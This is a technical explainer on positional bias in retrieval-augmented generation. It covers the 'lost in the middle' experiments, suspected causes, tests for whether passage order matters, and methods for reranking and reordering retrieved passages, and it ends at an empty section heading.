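# Reordering retrieved passages by relevance to counter positional bias in retrieval-augmented generation

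## Retrieval-augmented generation and the effect of passage position

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model passages fetched by a search system along with the question it has to answer. Without them, the model has only the information stored in its parameters during training, which doesn't include recent news or a client's files, as Tang, Li and colleagues note in their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026). RAG supplies the missing text when the question is asked, without changing the model.

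Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, which describes a system with two parts. The retriever searches for passages and returns an initial list of candidates, and the generator is a language model that reads them and writes the answer. In that first design, the generator read the question with one passage at a time and then combined the resulting probabilities, so the passages had no order. Systems now usually take the simpler approach of pasting all the passages, one after another, into a single prompt. This works with any model that can take a longer prompt, but it means that one passage has to come first and others have to be in the middle.

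### One question through the pipeline

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) includes the example question "who got the first nobel prize in physics", whose answer is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. The text to search is Wikipedia, split into passages of at most 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The retriever compares the question with the passages in the collection and returns the closest matches. It may look for shared words, as the BM25 formula does, or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Suppose the retriever returns five passages, from the articles "Asian Americans in science and technology", "List of Nobel laureates in Physics", "Scientist", "Norwegian Americans" and "Maria Goeppert Mayer". The list of laureates contains the answer, so it is the relevant passage, which papers also call the gold document. The other four are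 distractors, which are passages without the answer. Some distractors are much more likely than others to lead the model to a wrong answer.

Many systems then rerank the retrieved passages. A retriever has to search a whole collection quickly, so its designers tune it to miss as few relevant passages as possible rather than to rank the best one first. A reranker is a slower and usually stronger model that scores only the retrieved candidates. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Searching for Best Practices in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured the effect of reranking on MS MARCO, a large question-answering dataset. BM25 alone put a relevant passage in the top ten for about 25% of the questions. When a reranker called monoT5 rescored BM25's first 1,000 candidates, this rose to 54%, but reranking took 4.5 seconds per question.

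Next, a program writes the prompt. Liu and colleagues' template begins with an instruction to answer using only the search results and a warning that some of them may be irrelevant. The numbered passages come next, followed by the question. A passage's slot is its position among the passages, counted from the first. In the retriever's order, the list of laureates is in slot 2. The generator processes the whole prompt and writes its answer.

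In newer, agentic systems, the model decides as it works whether to search, what to search for and how often. Tang and colleagues observe that the stages stay the same and only control over them shifts.

The five passages carry the same information in any order, so their order should not affect the answer. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says that a model should give the same answer whether it gets three passages in the order 1, 2, 3 or 2, 3, 1. Language models have often failed to meet this requirement. Positional bias is a model's tendency to use a passage more or less depending on its position, regardless of its content.

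### Attention

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass information between tokens through attention. To produce the next token, the model computes a raw score for each earlier token and converts the scores into weights that determine how much each token contributes. If z<sub>j</sub> is the raw score of token j, its weight is exp(z<sub>j</sub>) divided by the sum of exp(z<sub>k</sub>) over all the earlier tokens k. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so more weight for one passage means less for the rest. The model repeats this in many layers, each working on the output of the layer below. In principle, a token can receive a high weight at any position, which is why Liu and colleagues call their experimental result "perhaps surprising".

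### The experiment behind "lost in the middle"

Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers that human annotators had marked in Wikipedia. For each question, they built prompts of 10, 20 or 30 passages, exactly one of which was relevant. The others were the passages that a retriever called Contriever ranked highest among those without the answer, so they resembled the irrelevant passages a real search might return. The researchers then changed only the position of the relevant passage and counted a reply as correct if it contained one of the annotated answers.

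They tested six models. These are the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a widely used OpenAI model of the time:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No passages | 56.1% |
| 20 passages, relevant one in slot 1 | 75.8% |
| 20 passages, relevant one in slot 5 | 57.2% |
| 20 passages, relevant one in slot 10 | 53.8% |
| 20 passages, relevant one in slot 15 | 55.4% |
| 20 passages, relevant one in slot 20 | 63.2% |
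| The relevant passage alone | 88.3% |

Accuracy formed a lopsided U when plotted against the slot of the passage containing the answer. It was high at the start, fell by 22 points towards the middle and partly recovered at the end. When the answer was in slot 10 or 15, the model did slightly worse than with no passages at all. Even with only ten passages, about 1,500 tokens, accuracy fell from 76.8% for slot 1 to 61.2% for slot 5.

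The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much reordering could improve accuracy. Accuracy averages 61% over the five slots that Liu and colleagues measured, so a method that always moved the relevant passage to slot 1 would gain about 15 points over an arbitrary order. It would gain less over an ordinary search ranking, which tends to put the relevant passage near the top already. It would still fall 12.5 points short of the 88.3% that the model reached with the relevant passage alone, because reordering leaves the 19 distractors in the prompt.

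People usually list search results with the best first, so a model might have learned from such lists to rely on the top. Liu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the distractors and stating in the prompt that the order was random. The curve was still U-shaped, though a little lower at the very start and a little higher elsewhere, so the expectation of a ranked list explains at most a small part of it. When they replaced the near misses with random Wikipedia passages, every model became more accurate, but position still mattered. A larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) barely changed accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo with four times the window stayed within 0.3 points of the standard version at every position.

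In a further test without natural language, models had to look up a random identifier in a list of up to 300 pairs. Several again did worst when the identifier was in the middle, and the larger GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell to 45.6% in the worst case. Putting the query before the list as well as after it raised that model's accuracy to 100%. The same change hardly affected how accuracy varied with position when models answered questions over passages, so the problem there is more than not knowing in advance what to look for.

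All six models date from 2023 or earlier, and the bias differs from model to model. *BERAG* (2026) finds that Qwen3-VL, a recent model for images and text, still does best when the relevant passage is in one of the first four positions. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), however, finds that its generators drew about evenly on passages in shuffled order.

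### Suspected causes

Positional bias may come partly from the training text. In web pages, books and code, the most recent words are usually the best predictors of the next word, so training teaches a model to attend to nearby text. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023) make this argument in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*. The argument explains a bias toward the end of the prompt better than a bias toward the beginning.

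Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle* (a different paper with the same main title), produced both ends of the U in small models that they trained from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models trained to repeat a whole list tended to begin with its first items, while those trained to repeat only the last few were better at recalling items near the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together developed the full U-shaped pattern. The preference for early items also depended on the architecture, since it did not appear in T5, whose encoder processes text in both directions.

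Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Nearly all later tokens can therefore attend to the early ones, and each added layer gives the early tokens' content more indirect routes to the end of the prompt. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a simplified network with only attention, all influence shifts to the first token as layers are added. Real models do not show this complete shift. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, included residual connections, which carry each token's own state forward from layer to layer and so preserve the influence of the latest tokens. With both effects included, the predicted curve is often U-shaped, with the most influence at the start and end of the prompt. Across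 30 combinations of model and dataset, its average distance from the measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory.

Position encodings, which tell a model the order of its tokens, are the most disputed of the proposed causes. Under the most common scheme, RoPE, attention tends to fade with distance. Peysakhovich and Lerer think this makes it easier for a model to learn to attend to recent text, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues name position encodings and causal attention as the two sources of the bias. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found a U-shaped bias in networks with random weights, before any training, and found nearly the same U after removing RoPE. This is good evidence that a U-shaped bias can exist without training or RoPE. It is weaker evidence about how position affects a model's answers, because Chowdhury measured how strongly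 the output responds to each input position and says that this is not a direct measure of retrieval accuracy.

An older result also counts against explaining the bias by the causal mask alone. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, whose encoder does not apply a causal mask to the passages. When the prompt was no longer than the model's training texts, accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst passage positions. With longer prompts, the U-shaped accuracy curve returned. Several causes probably contribute, in proportions that differ between models. Chowdhury wrote in 2026 that the mechanism "remains debated".

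### From the bias to the workaround

Reordering passages doesn't require knowing what causes the curve. If a generator answers best when the relevant passage comes first, the system can put that passage first. In a test with ordinary search results, Liu and colleagues found that increasing the number of passages from 20 to 50 raised accuracy by only about 1.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% for Claude-1.3. They proposed either improving reranking, to move relevant text closer to the start of the prompt, or shortening the list. The following year, *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) described reordering as a "commonly adopted workaround".

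The workaround has two steps, scoring and placing, and a system can get one right and the other wrong. Scoring rates each passage's relevance to the question to produce a ranking, and is called reranking when the system applies it to passages it has already retrieved. Placing, or reordering, assigns the ranked passages to positions in the prompt. In their comparison of RAG designs, Wang and colleagues treat reranking and reordering as separate modules and call the second "repacking".

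In the Nobel example, a good reranker would lift the list of laureates from second rank to first, but the best place for it in the prompt depends on the generator. The list should go in slot 1 if the generator has a strong bias towards the start of the prompt, and in slot 5, right before the question, if it makes most use of recent text.

Reordering also depends on the relevance scores to identify the passage that holds the answer. Hsieh and colleagues warn that the method's performance "relies heavily on the correct ranking of the documents". Suppose the scorer gives the highest score to the article on Maria Goeppert Mayer, who won the physics prize decades after Röntgen. The best slot then goes to a distractor. If the list of laureates that holds the answer is scored badly, it could land around slot 10 in a prompt of 20 passages, where GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than with no passages.

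## Testing whether passage order matters for a given model

Reordering can only help if the generator's accuracy depends on where the relevant passage appears. Models differ so much in this that published results for one are a poor guide to another, but two tests can show whether order matters for a particular system. The rotation test moves one relevant passage through every position to find where the generator uses it best. The order test rearranges real search results to measure how much accuracy a better order could add. Both tests require questions with known answers but no access to the model's internals, so they also work on a commercial model that accepts only prompts.

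### The rotation test

1. Collect questions with known answers and, for each question, a passage that contains the answer.
2. Run the system's own retriever on each question and keep the highest-ranked passages that lack the answer. A prompt of k passages needs k − 1 of these distractors.
3. Write k prompts for each question. The relevant passage goes in slot 1 of the first prompt, slot 2 of the second and so on, while the distractors keep the same order around it.
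4. Run the generator on every prompt with identical settings, always taking the most probable next token so that random sampling adds no noise.
5. Score the answers and compute the accuracy for each slot.
6. For comparison, run the same questions with no passages and with the relevant passage alone.

The prompts for a question differ only in the position of the relevant passage, so only position can explain a difference in accuracy. In *Lost at the End*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) built their prompts this way but tested only the first, middle and last positions. Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) used six evenly spaced positions in *HELMET*, a benchmark for prompts of up to 128K tokens. Testing fewer positions saves money but can miss the best one. With 500 questions and 20 passages, testing all 20 positions takes 10,000 model calls, while testing three takes 1,500.

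A team without labelled questions can use a public dataset. The LessWrong post *lost in the middle replicates* repeats part of the 2023 *Lost in the Middle* experiment on Llama-2 7B, using the original public data. That dataset has 2,655 ten-passage prompts for each of three positions of the relevant passage. However, the team doesn't choose the distractors in these prompts, and the choice of distractors can determine the result.

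Hutter, Rau and colleagues (*Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, 2025) placed a relevant passage in each slot of five-passage prompts in turn. The distractors were random Wikipedia passages in one version and, in another, passages that BM25 had ranked high for the question but that lacked the answer. The table gives the change in score between slot 1 and slot 5 on Natural Questions.

| Model | Better end of the prompt | Change with random distractors | Change with retrieved distractors |
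|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Start | 1.16% | 12.45% |
| Solar 10.7B | Start | 1.34% | 2.72% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | End | 1.95% | 6.81% |

A test with random passages would have missed nearly all of Llama 2's bias.

Questions that the model can answer from memory also flatten the curve, because the answer then depends less on the passage. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.3 70B answered 92% of their TriviaQA questions without passages. It answered only 50% on PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things, and the smaller models in the study showed stronger effects of position on that dataset. The run without passages in step 6 identifies the questions to exclude when measuring the bias itself.

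The test prompt should match the one the system will use, including its instructions and length. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) added a common instruction telling the model to admit when the text lacks the answer. With the prompt at GPT-5 mini's full 272,000 tokens, this cut the model's accuracy on plainly stated facts from 89% to 72%. The failures clustered in the middle and later parts of long prompts, so one line of instructions can change how much positional bias a test finds. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) report in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* that the pattern of positional bias also changes as a prompt fills the model's context window.

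Cuconasu and colleagues' results for Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, show how to read the output. Each prompt had five passages, including four weak distractors, which seldom led the model to a wrong answer.

| Slot of the relevant passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.80% | 79.00% | 79.20% | 79.93% | 82.73% |

Reordering could add less than the 3.7 points that separate the best and worst slots. A random order puts the relevant passage in each slot equally often, so its accuracy is the average of the five figures, 80.3%. Always putting the relevant passage in slot 5 would add 2.4 points. In general, the gain from perfect placement is the largest a<sub>j</sub> minus the mean of all of them, where a<sub>j</sub> is the accuracy with the relevant passage in slot j. The same calculation gave about 15 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo with 20 passages in 2023.

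### The order test

Every prompt in a rotation test contains exactly one relevant passage. Real search results may contain several or none, and a decent retriever has already put the relevant ones near the top. The order test therefore takes the retrieved passages as they come and compares four arrangements of them:

- retriever order, with the highest-ranked passage first
- reversed order, with the highest-ranked passage last, which puts it next to the question in prompts that end with the question
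- a random shuffle, drawn afresh for each question
- an oracle order, which uses labels to put the relevant passages in the slots that did best in the rotation test

No live system can produce the oracle order, because the relevance labels come from someone who already knows the answer. The oracle order tests how well the model would do with a perfect relevance scorer, and the shuffle tests how well it does when passages are placed without regard to relevance. A real scorer makes mistakes, so it puts fewer relevant passages in the best slots than the oracle does. The difference between the oracle and shuffle results is therefore the most that reordering by relevance can gain, on average, over an arbitrary order.

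The rotation test gives a rough forecast of that limit. Let h be the share of questions for which the retriever returns a relevant passage, and suppose that it returns only one each time. The limit is then

h × (largest a<sub>j</sub> − mean a<sub>j</sub>),

because the oracle has nothing to move when no relevant passage is there. With the Qwen figures above and a retriever that succeeds on 80% of questions, it comes to 1.9 points. Someone who tried every possible order and kept whichever one produced the right answer would score higher, but only by using the answer key to pick out lucky guesses.

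Most systems start from the retriever's order, not a shuffled one, so the relevant measure for deciding whether to reorder is the score with oracle order minus the score with retriever order. This difference can be small even when positional bias is large. Liu, Gu and colleagues tested the generator Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads both images and text, on 254 questions for which the retriever had put a relevant passage in the top ten. It scored 47.6% with that passage where the retriever had ranked it, 50.8% with it in slot 1 and 42.1% with it in slot 10. Moving the passage to the end clearly lowered the score, while moving it to the front raised it by 3.2 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to +6.7), so even perfect labels produced no gain distinguishable from zero.

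When a list contains several relevant passages, the oracle should fill the best slot first. On 240 questions with two relevant passages each, Liu, Gu and colleagues got 50.8% with one relevant passage in slot 1, but 41.7% with both in the prompt, in slots 5 and 10. With relevant passages in slots 1 and 10, the model reached 53.8%, which was not reliably better than slot 1 alone.

In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of order without the oracle. They gave 11 models between 5 and 100 retrieved passages for each of 1,500 questions, in retriever, reversed and shuffled order. They scored each question as 1 minus twice the standard deviation of its correctness across the orders, so a question scores 1 if the model is right in all three orders or wrong in all three, and about 0.06 otherwise. Every model averaged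 above 0.80, and GPT-4o and o3-mini averaged above 0.90.

Even at an average score of 90%, passage order changes the outcome for about 11% of questions, and at 80% it changes about 21%. Some answers go from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, so total accuracy can stay level while individual answers change. A team that cares about consistent answers should count these changes as well as the average.

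### How many questions the tests need

Sampling noise can hide a gain of two or three percentage points or create a false one. Suppose a generator answers about 70% of 500 questions correctly. The standard error of that accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points, so the 95% interval extends about 4 points either way. If two passage orders were each tested on a different set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 2.9 points.

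Testing both orders on the same questions makes the comparison more precise. On most questions, the model is right with both orders or wrong with both, and these questions don't show which order is better. If the model is right with only one of the orders on a share d of n questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(d/n). With 10% disagreement and 500 questions, that is √(0.1/500), or 1.4 percentage points. A difference must be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so gains under 3 points are hard to detect.

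If two passage orders give different results on 10% of 500 questions, they differ on 50. If the new order gives the correct answer on 32 of those and the old order on 18, the new order is ahead by 14 questions, or 2.8 percentage points. A fair coin tossed 50 times gives a split at least that uneven between 6 and 7 times in 100. McNemar's test makes this comparison. The paired bootstrap, which Liu, Gu and colleagues used for most of their results, draws questions at random from the test set thousands of times, recomputes the difference each time and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of those differences.

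If two passage orders give different results on 10% of questions, a test needs about 490 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 4 points, 870 for 3 points, 1,960 for 2 points and 7,840 for 1 point. The number of questions needed rises in proportion to the rate of disagreement. Perfect placement gains at most 2.4 points on the Qwen 2.5 7B curve, so a test with 500 questions would probably miss even that gain.

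The highest score in a rotation test is also partly due to luck. If you use the same questions to pick the best slot and to measure the gain from using it, you will overestimate the gain. Cuconasu and colleagues avoided this by drawing separate samples of 500 questions from each of three datasets for their rotation and order tests. Comparing many models and arrangements creates a similar problem, since about one in twenty comparisons will look significant at the 95% level when there is no real difference.

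Accuracy can vary between runs even when the questions and passage order stay the same. When Liu, Gu and colleagues upgraded a software library, 96.6% of their model's outputs stayed identical and its accuracy moved by 0.8 points. Running one arrangement twice measures this noise, and averaging the results of several shuffles keeps the baseline from depending on a single lucky shuffle.

*Lost in the Evidence?* (2026), which tried to reproduce earlier findings on passage order, identifies the choice of questions as a major source of disagreement among them. Small question sets hid order effects in some cases and exaggerated them in others. The paper recommends drawing repeated subsets of several sizes and using a size at which the trend stays stable. It also notes that conclusions from idealised set-ups do not always hold for real retrieval, so the order test is worth running even after a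 rotation test has found a clear bias.

### How the bias differs between models

Even in 2023, not every model showed the U-shaped curve. Of the larger models from that year that Hutter and colleagues tested, two did best with the relevant passage early, while Mixtral did best with it late. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, Llama 2 7B showed an upside-down U, with better results for slots 2, 3 and 4 than for slots 1 and 5.

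The models of 2024 were often less sensitive to passage position. Cuconasu and colleagues found the most pronounced bias in Qwen 2.5 7B, whose curve spans less than 4 points. Three Llama 3 models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, had flatter curves. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained the Llama models to resist the effect, though they have no direct evidence of this. The flatter curves could also be due to the large number of answers the models have memorised.

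Training can change the bias. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B model during extra training on long texts. At prompt lengths of 16K to 64K tokens, the model gave the correct answer an especially low probability when the supporting text was between 30% and 80% of the way through the prompt. This weakness shrank substantially as training continued.

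*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* used a different kind of measurement. The researchers removed passages in many combinations to estimate how much each one raised the probability of the generated answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B on ten short passages at a time. When the passages were shuffled, the models drew about evenly on each position, as an unbiased model would, because every position was equally likely to hold a useful passage. When the passages were in ranked order, the models drew more on the early ones, but those were also the most likely to be useful, and the prompt told the models that the list was ranked.

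The attribution study found that models used the shuffled passages evenly, which is compatible with the small bias in Cuconasu and colleagues' rotation test. The study used 100 or 200 questions per dataset and passages averaging 50 to 90 words, and it measured influence rather than accuracy, so it could easily have missed an effect of two or three points.

Much larger effects appear in models that read images as well as text. Liu, Gu and colleagues asked such models about pictured objects and places, and filled the prompts with distractors that a strong retriever had ranked near the top. Across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and two datasets, accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher with the relevant passage in slot 1 than in slot 10. They also compared three sizes of the same model on one of the datasets, InfoSeek.

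| Model | Slot 1 | Slot 5 | Slot 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 40.7% | 26.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% | 32.3% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 47.8% | 40.5% | 37.3% |

The gap between the first and last slots narrowed to 10.5 points with the largest model, mainly because it did better in the later slots. For the 7B model, the gap grew from about 7 points with three passages to 17.5 with twenty.

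The images do not seem to cause this bias. When the researchers removed only the images, the gap stayed at least as large in all three cases they tried. However, the same three models favoured the first slot over the last by only 5 to 7 points on ordinary text questions from Natural Questions. The size of the bias therefore depends heavily on the questions and distractors, and a figure from one task is not a reliable estimate for another.

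The best position for the relevant passage can differ even between related models. Qwen 2.5 7B did slightly better with it last, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B did much better with it first. Cuconasu and colleagues put the question right after the last passage, whereas Liu, Gu and colleagues put it before the passages. This may explain part of the difference, but neither study tested it. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) found a U-shaped curve in RAG with images, with accuracy 11% higher at the end than in the middle on an image task. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) used questions that need two to four linked facts and got its best answers with the relevant passages at the end and its worst with them in the middle.

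### Long prompts and the strongest models of 2026

For very long prompts, most of the evidence comes from needle tests, which hide a fact at a chosen depth in a long text and then ask about it. They resemble a rotation test with harmless distractors, where Hutter and colleagues saw hardly any bias. Yen and colleagues found in 2024 that most of their 59 models had perfect scores on the simple version, and that scores on synthetic tests like these did not reliably predict performance on realistic tasks. Similar accuracy at every depth is therefore weak evidence that order will not matter in RAG, although accuracy that changes with depth is still a warning that it might.

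Ebrahimzadeh and Salili made the test harder by inserting invented facts about the characters into Balzac's novels and asking some questions that required an inference. They tested ten depths and ten lengths, up to each model's full context window. Gemini 2.5 Flash, at up to a million tokens, and DeepSeek V3.2, at up to 128,000, extracted stated facts almost perfectly from every depth. GPT-5 mini fell to about 80% when the facts were halfway through the text. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy followed a strong U-shaped curve, dropping to nearly 50% in the middle on inference questions. All four models date from 2025, and three are their makers' smaller, cheaper versions.

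The kind of lookup also matters. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) asked Claude for facts identified by an exact combination of drug, target and laboratory test, and found no loss in the middle of the context with up to 97.5% of the window in use. Finding the one record that matches a query exactly is easier than answering a question that several passages seem to address, which is what RAG usually requires.

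Newer models can still fail badly when the task is in the middle of a prompt. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed school mathematics problems inside filler text and tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi k2.5. With the problem in the middle of a prompt of only 8K tokens, Kimi k2.5 solved 40% of the problems and a Qwen model solved 4%. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem at the end alone. At 64K tokens, two of the four models examined were still 10 to 12 points short with the second copy. Each figure is based on 50 problems, but the drops are far too large to be noise. These results are more relevant to where to put the question than to where to put the passages, since RAG prompts usually state the question at one end.

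The closest evidence on the leading models of late 2026 is indirect. *VELD-QA* (2026) tests models on questions about long documents, giving them either only the relevant pages or the three pages that a retriever ranked highest. When those three included every relevant page, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the relevant pages alone. Reordering leaves the distracting pages in the prompt, so it is unlikely to recover more than this loss, and position may account for only part of it. The gap could well be wider with twenty or fifty pages.

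The older Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 20 and 26 points in the same comparison. In 87% of their errors, they cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it, which suggests they had more trouble reading the page amid other material than finding it. Moving the page to a better position might help, but only a rotation test on those models would show whether it does. Retrieval was the larger problem for GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models. When the retriever missed a relevant page, they scored 35 to 39 points below their accuracy with the relevant pages alone, and reordering the retrieved pages cannot recover a missing one.

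## Scoring passages by prompted relevance and by query likelihood

A live system doesn't have the labels used to produce the oracle order, so it has to estimate each retrieved passage's relevance from the text alone. An ordinary language model can do this without being trained to rank passages. One method, relevance prompting, is to ask the model whether a passage answers the question. Another, query likelihood, is to score each passage by the probability the model assigns to the question given that passage.

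### Asking whether a passage is relevant

*Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example of relevance prompting. The prompt contains one passage, the question, and an instruction to reply "Yes" or "No" depending on whether the passage includes an answer.

The bare replies would leave many passages tied, so the program reads the probabilities behind them. If z<sub>yes</sub> and z<sub>no</sub> are the model's raw scores for the two words as the next token, the passage's score is

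exp(z<sub>yes</sub>) / (exp(z<sub>yes</sub>) + exp(z<sub>no</sub>)).

A passage with raw scores of 2.0 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No" gets a relevance score of 0.82, and one with 1.0 and 0.5 gets 0.62. The model would answer "Yes" to both, but the first passage ranks higher.

Researchers call this pointwise scoring because the model scores one passage at a time, so shuffling the list leaves every score unchanged. But the model can't compare passages, so the ranking is right only if a score of 0.8 means the same for one passage as for another. *ResRank*, a 2026 paper on reranking, reports that early pointwise methods had difficulty with this.

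A graded scale lets the model rate a passage as partly relevant. In *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models*, Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues (2026) used four levels, from 0 for a passage unrelated to the question to 3 for one devoted to it that contains the exact answer. The score is the expected grade, which is the sum of each grade multiplied by its probability. If the model gives the grades 0 to 3 probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the passage scores 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.9.

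Ebrahimi and colleagues measured the rankings with nDCG@10, the usual metric for rerankers. It adds up credit for relevant passages in the top ten, with more credit for higher ranks, and divides the total by that of a perfect ranking. If only one passage is relevant, the ranking scores 100 when that passage is at rank 1, 63 at rank 2, 50 at rank 3 and 29 at rank 10.

They tried both the yes/no and graded scales on 14 datasets with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for fixed options without generating text. The graded scale did better on 13 of them and raised the average from 41.4 to 43.2. Jev's yes/no probabilities had clustered near 0 and 1, which made it hard to separate one good passage from another. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the average rose only from 42.4 to 42.9, so the benefit of a graded scale depends on the model.

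### Ranking many passages at once

Sun and colleagues proposed RankGPT, a listwise ranking method that prompts the model with a numbered list of passages and asks for the numbers in order of relevance, such as [2] > [3] > [1]. This lets the model compare passages directly. The method needs only the model's written reply, so it could be used with GPT-4, whose interface didn't reveal token probabilities in 2023. In their tests, RankGPT ranked passages better than yes/no prompts or query likelihood did.

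Long lists need a sliding window. To rank 100 passages with a window of 20 and a step of 10, the model first orders passages 81 to 100. It then orders the passages in positions 71 to 90, which now include the best ten from the first window, and continues to the top of the list. A relevant passage at the bottom can reach rank 1 if the model puts it in the upper half of every window.

The written replies can be faulty. Over 97 questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo left out passages 153 times and repeated passages 14 times. GPT-4 left out only one passage, but it returned no ranking 11 times, for instance replying that no passage was directly relevant. The program puts omitted passages at the end in their original order.

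In pairwise ranking, each prompt contains two passages, and the model picks the more relevant one. A passage gets one point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie. Comparing every pair of n passages takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 190 for 20 passages, but sorting methods need fewer.

### Trained cross-encoders

The main alternative to prompting is a cross-encoder, a model trained to process the question and a passage together and return a relevance score. Unlike an embedding retriever, which encodes the two texts separately, a cross-encoder can match individual words of one against the other. monoT5, the reranker that lifted BM25's results on MS MARCO, works much like a yes/no prompt. It is trained to output "true" for relevant passages, and the probability of that word is the score.

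Cross-encoders are usually pointwise, so their scores don't depend on the retriever's order either. Training lets a small model score passages for relevance, but the benefit may not carry over to questions unlike those in the training data.

### Query likelihood

Search researchers were already ranking documents by the probability of the query in 1998, using word counts from each document. In *Improving Passage Retrieval with Zero-Shot Question Generation* (2022), Sachan, Lewis and colleagues replaced the counts with a pretrained language model. Their prompt contains the passage and the instruction "Please write a question based on this passage". The program supplies the user's question as the continuation, so the model generates no text, and a single pass gives the probability of each token in the question. The passage's score is the average of these log-probabilities.

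Bayes' rule explains why this can measure relevance. For a passage z and a question q,

log p(z | q) = log p(q | z) + log p(z) − log p(q).

The last term is the same for every passage, so it can't affect the ranking. Sachan and colleagues assumed that all passages are equally likely before the question is known, which removes log p(z) and leaves only the probability of the question given the passage. When they reranked BM25's top 1,000 passages for Natural Questions with the 3-billion-parameter model T0-3B, the share of questions with an answer among the top 20 passages rose from 62.9% to 78.6%.

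Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LongLLMLingua*, adapted the score for a method that shortens long prompts. They added a fixed sentence after the question, "We can get the answer to this question in the given documents", and reversed the sign:

r<sub>k</sub> = −(1/N) Σ log p(x<sub>i</sub> | passage k, x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>).

Here x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>N</sub> are the tokens of the question and the fixed sentence, and r<sub>k</sub> is their mean negative log-probability. A lower value means a more relevant passage. The paper describes keeping the documents with higher r<sub>k</sub>, which contradicts the minus sign in its formula. A program that uses the formula as printed should therefore sort passages from low to high.

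Consider the question "Who discovered X-rays?", treated as four tokens, and two invented passages:

- Passage A: "Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895."
- Passage B: "Maria Goeppert Mayer shared the physics prize in 1963."

Suppose the scoring model assigns these probabilities, which are also invented:

| Token | After passage A | After passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Who | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| discovered | 0.4 | 0.02 |
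| X-rays | 0.8 | 0.001 |
| ? | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For passage A, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.92, 0.22 and 0.11, which add up to 1.94 and average 0.48 per token. For passage B, they are 0.69, 3.91, 6.91 and 0.11, which add up to 11.62 and average 2.90. Passage A ranks higher only because "discovered" and "X-rays" are more probable after it; the other two tokens are equally probable after either passage.

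The full score includes the fixed sentence. If that sentence has 12 tokens, averaging 0.5 after passage A and 0.6 after passage B, the scores are (1.94 + 6.0)/16 = 0.50 for A and (11.62 + 7.2)/16 = 1.18 for B. The ranking is the same, but the gap is smaller because most of the tokens now come from the fixed sentence. Jiang and colleagues found the sentence mildly useful. Removing it lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 77.2% to 75.1% with the relevant passage in slot 1, and by less than a point in the other slots they tested.

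The scoring model can be different from the generator. Jiang and colleagues scored passages with Llama 2 7B Chat and sent the result to GPT-3.5-Turbo. This avoids the main practical obstacle, that many commercial interfaces don't return the probabilities of text supplied by the user.

Query likelihood can give a high score to a passage that doesn't answer the question. For example, the passage "Many pupils ask who discovered X-rays" would make the question "Who discovered X-rays?" very probable but doesn't name the discoverer. The score measures how probable the passage makes the question, which is only a proxy for whether the passage contains the answer.

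### Why the reverse works worse

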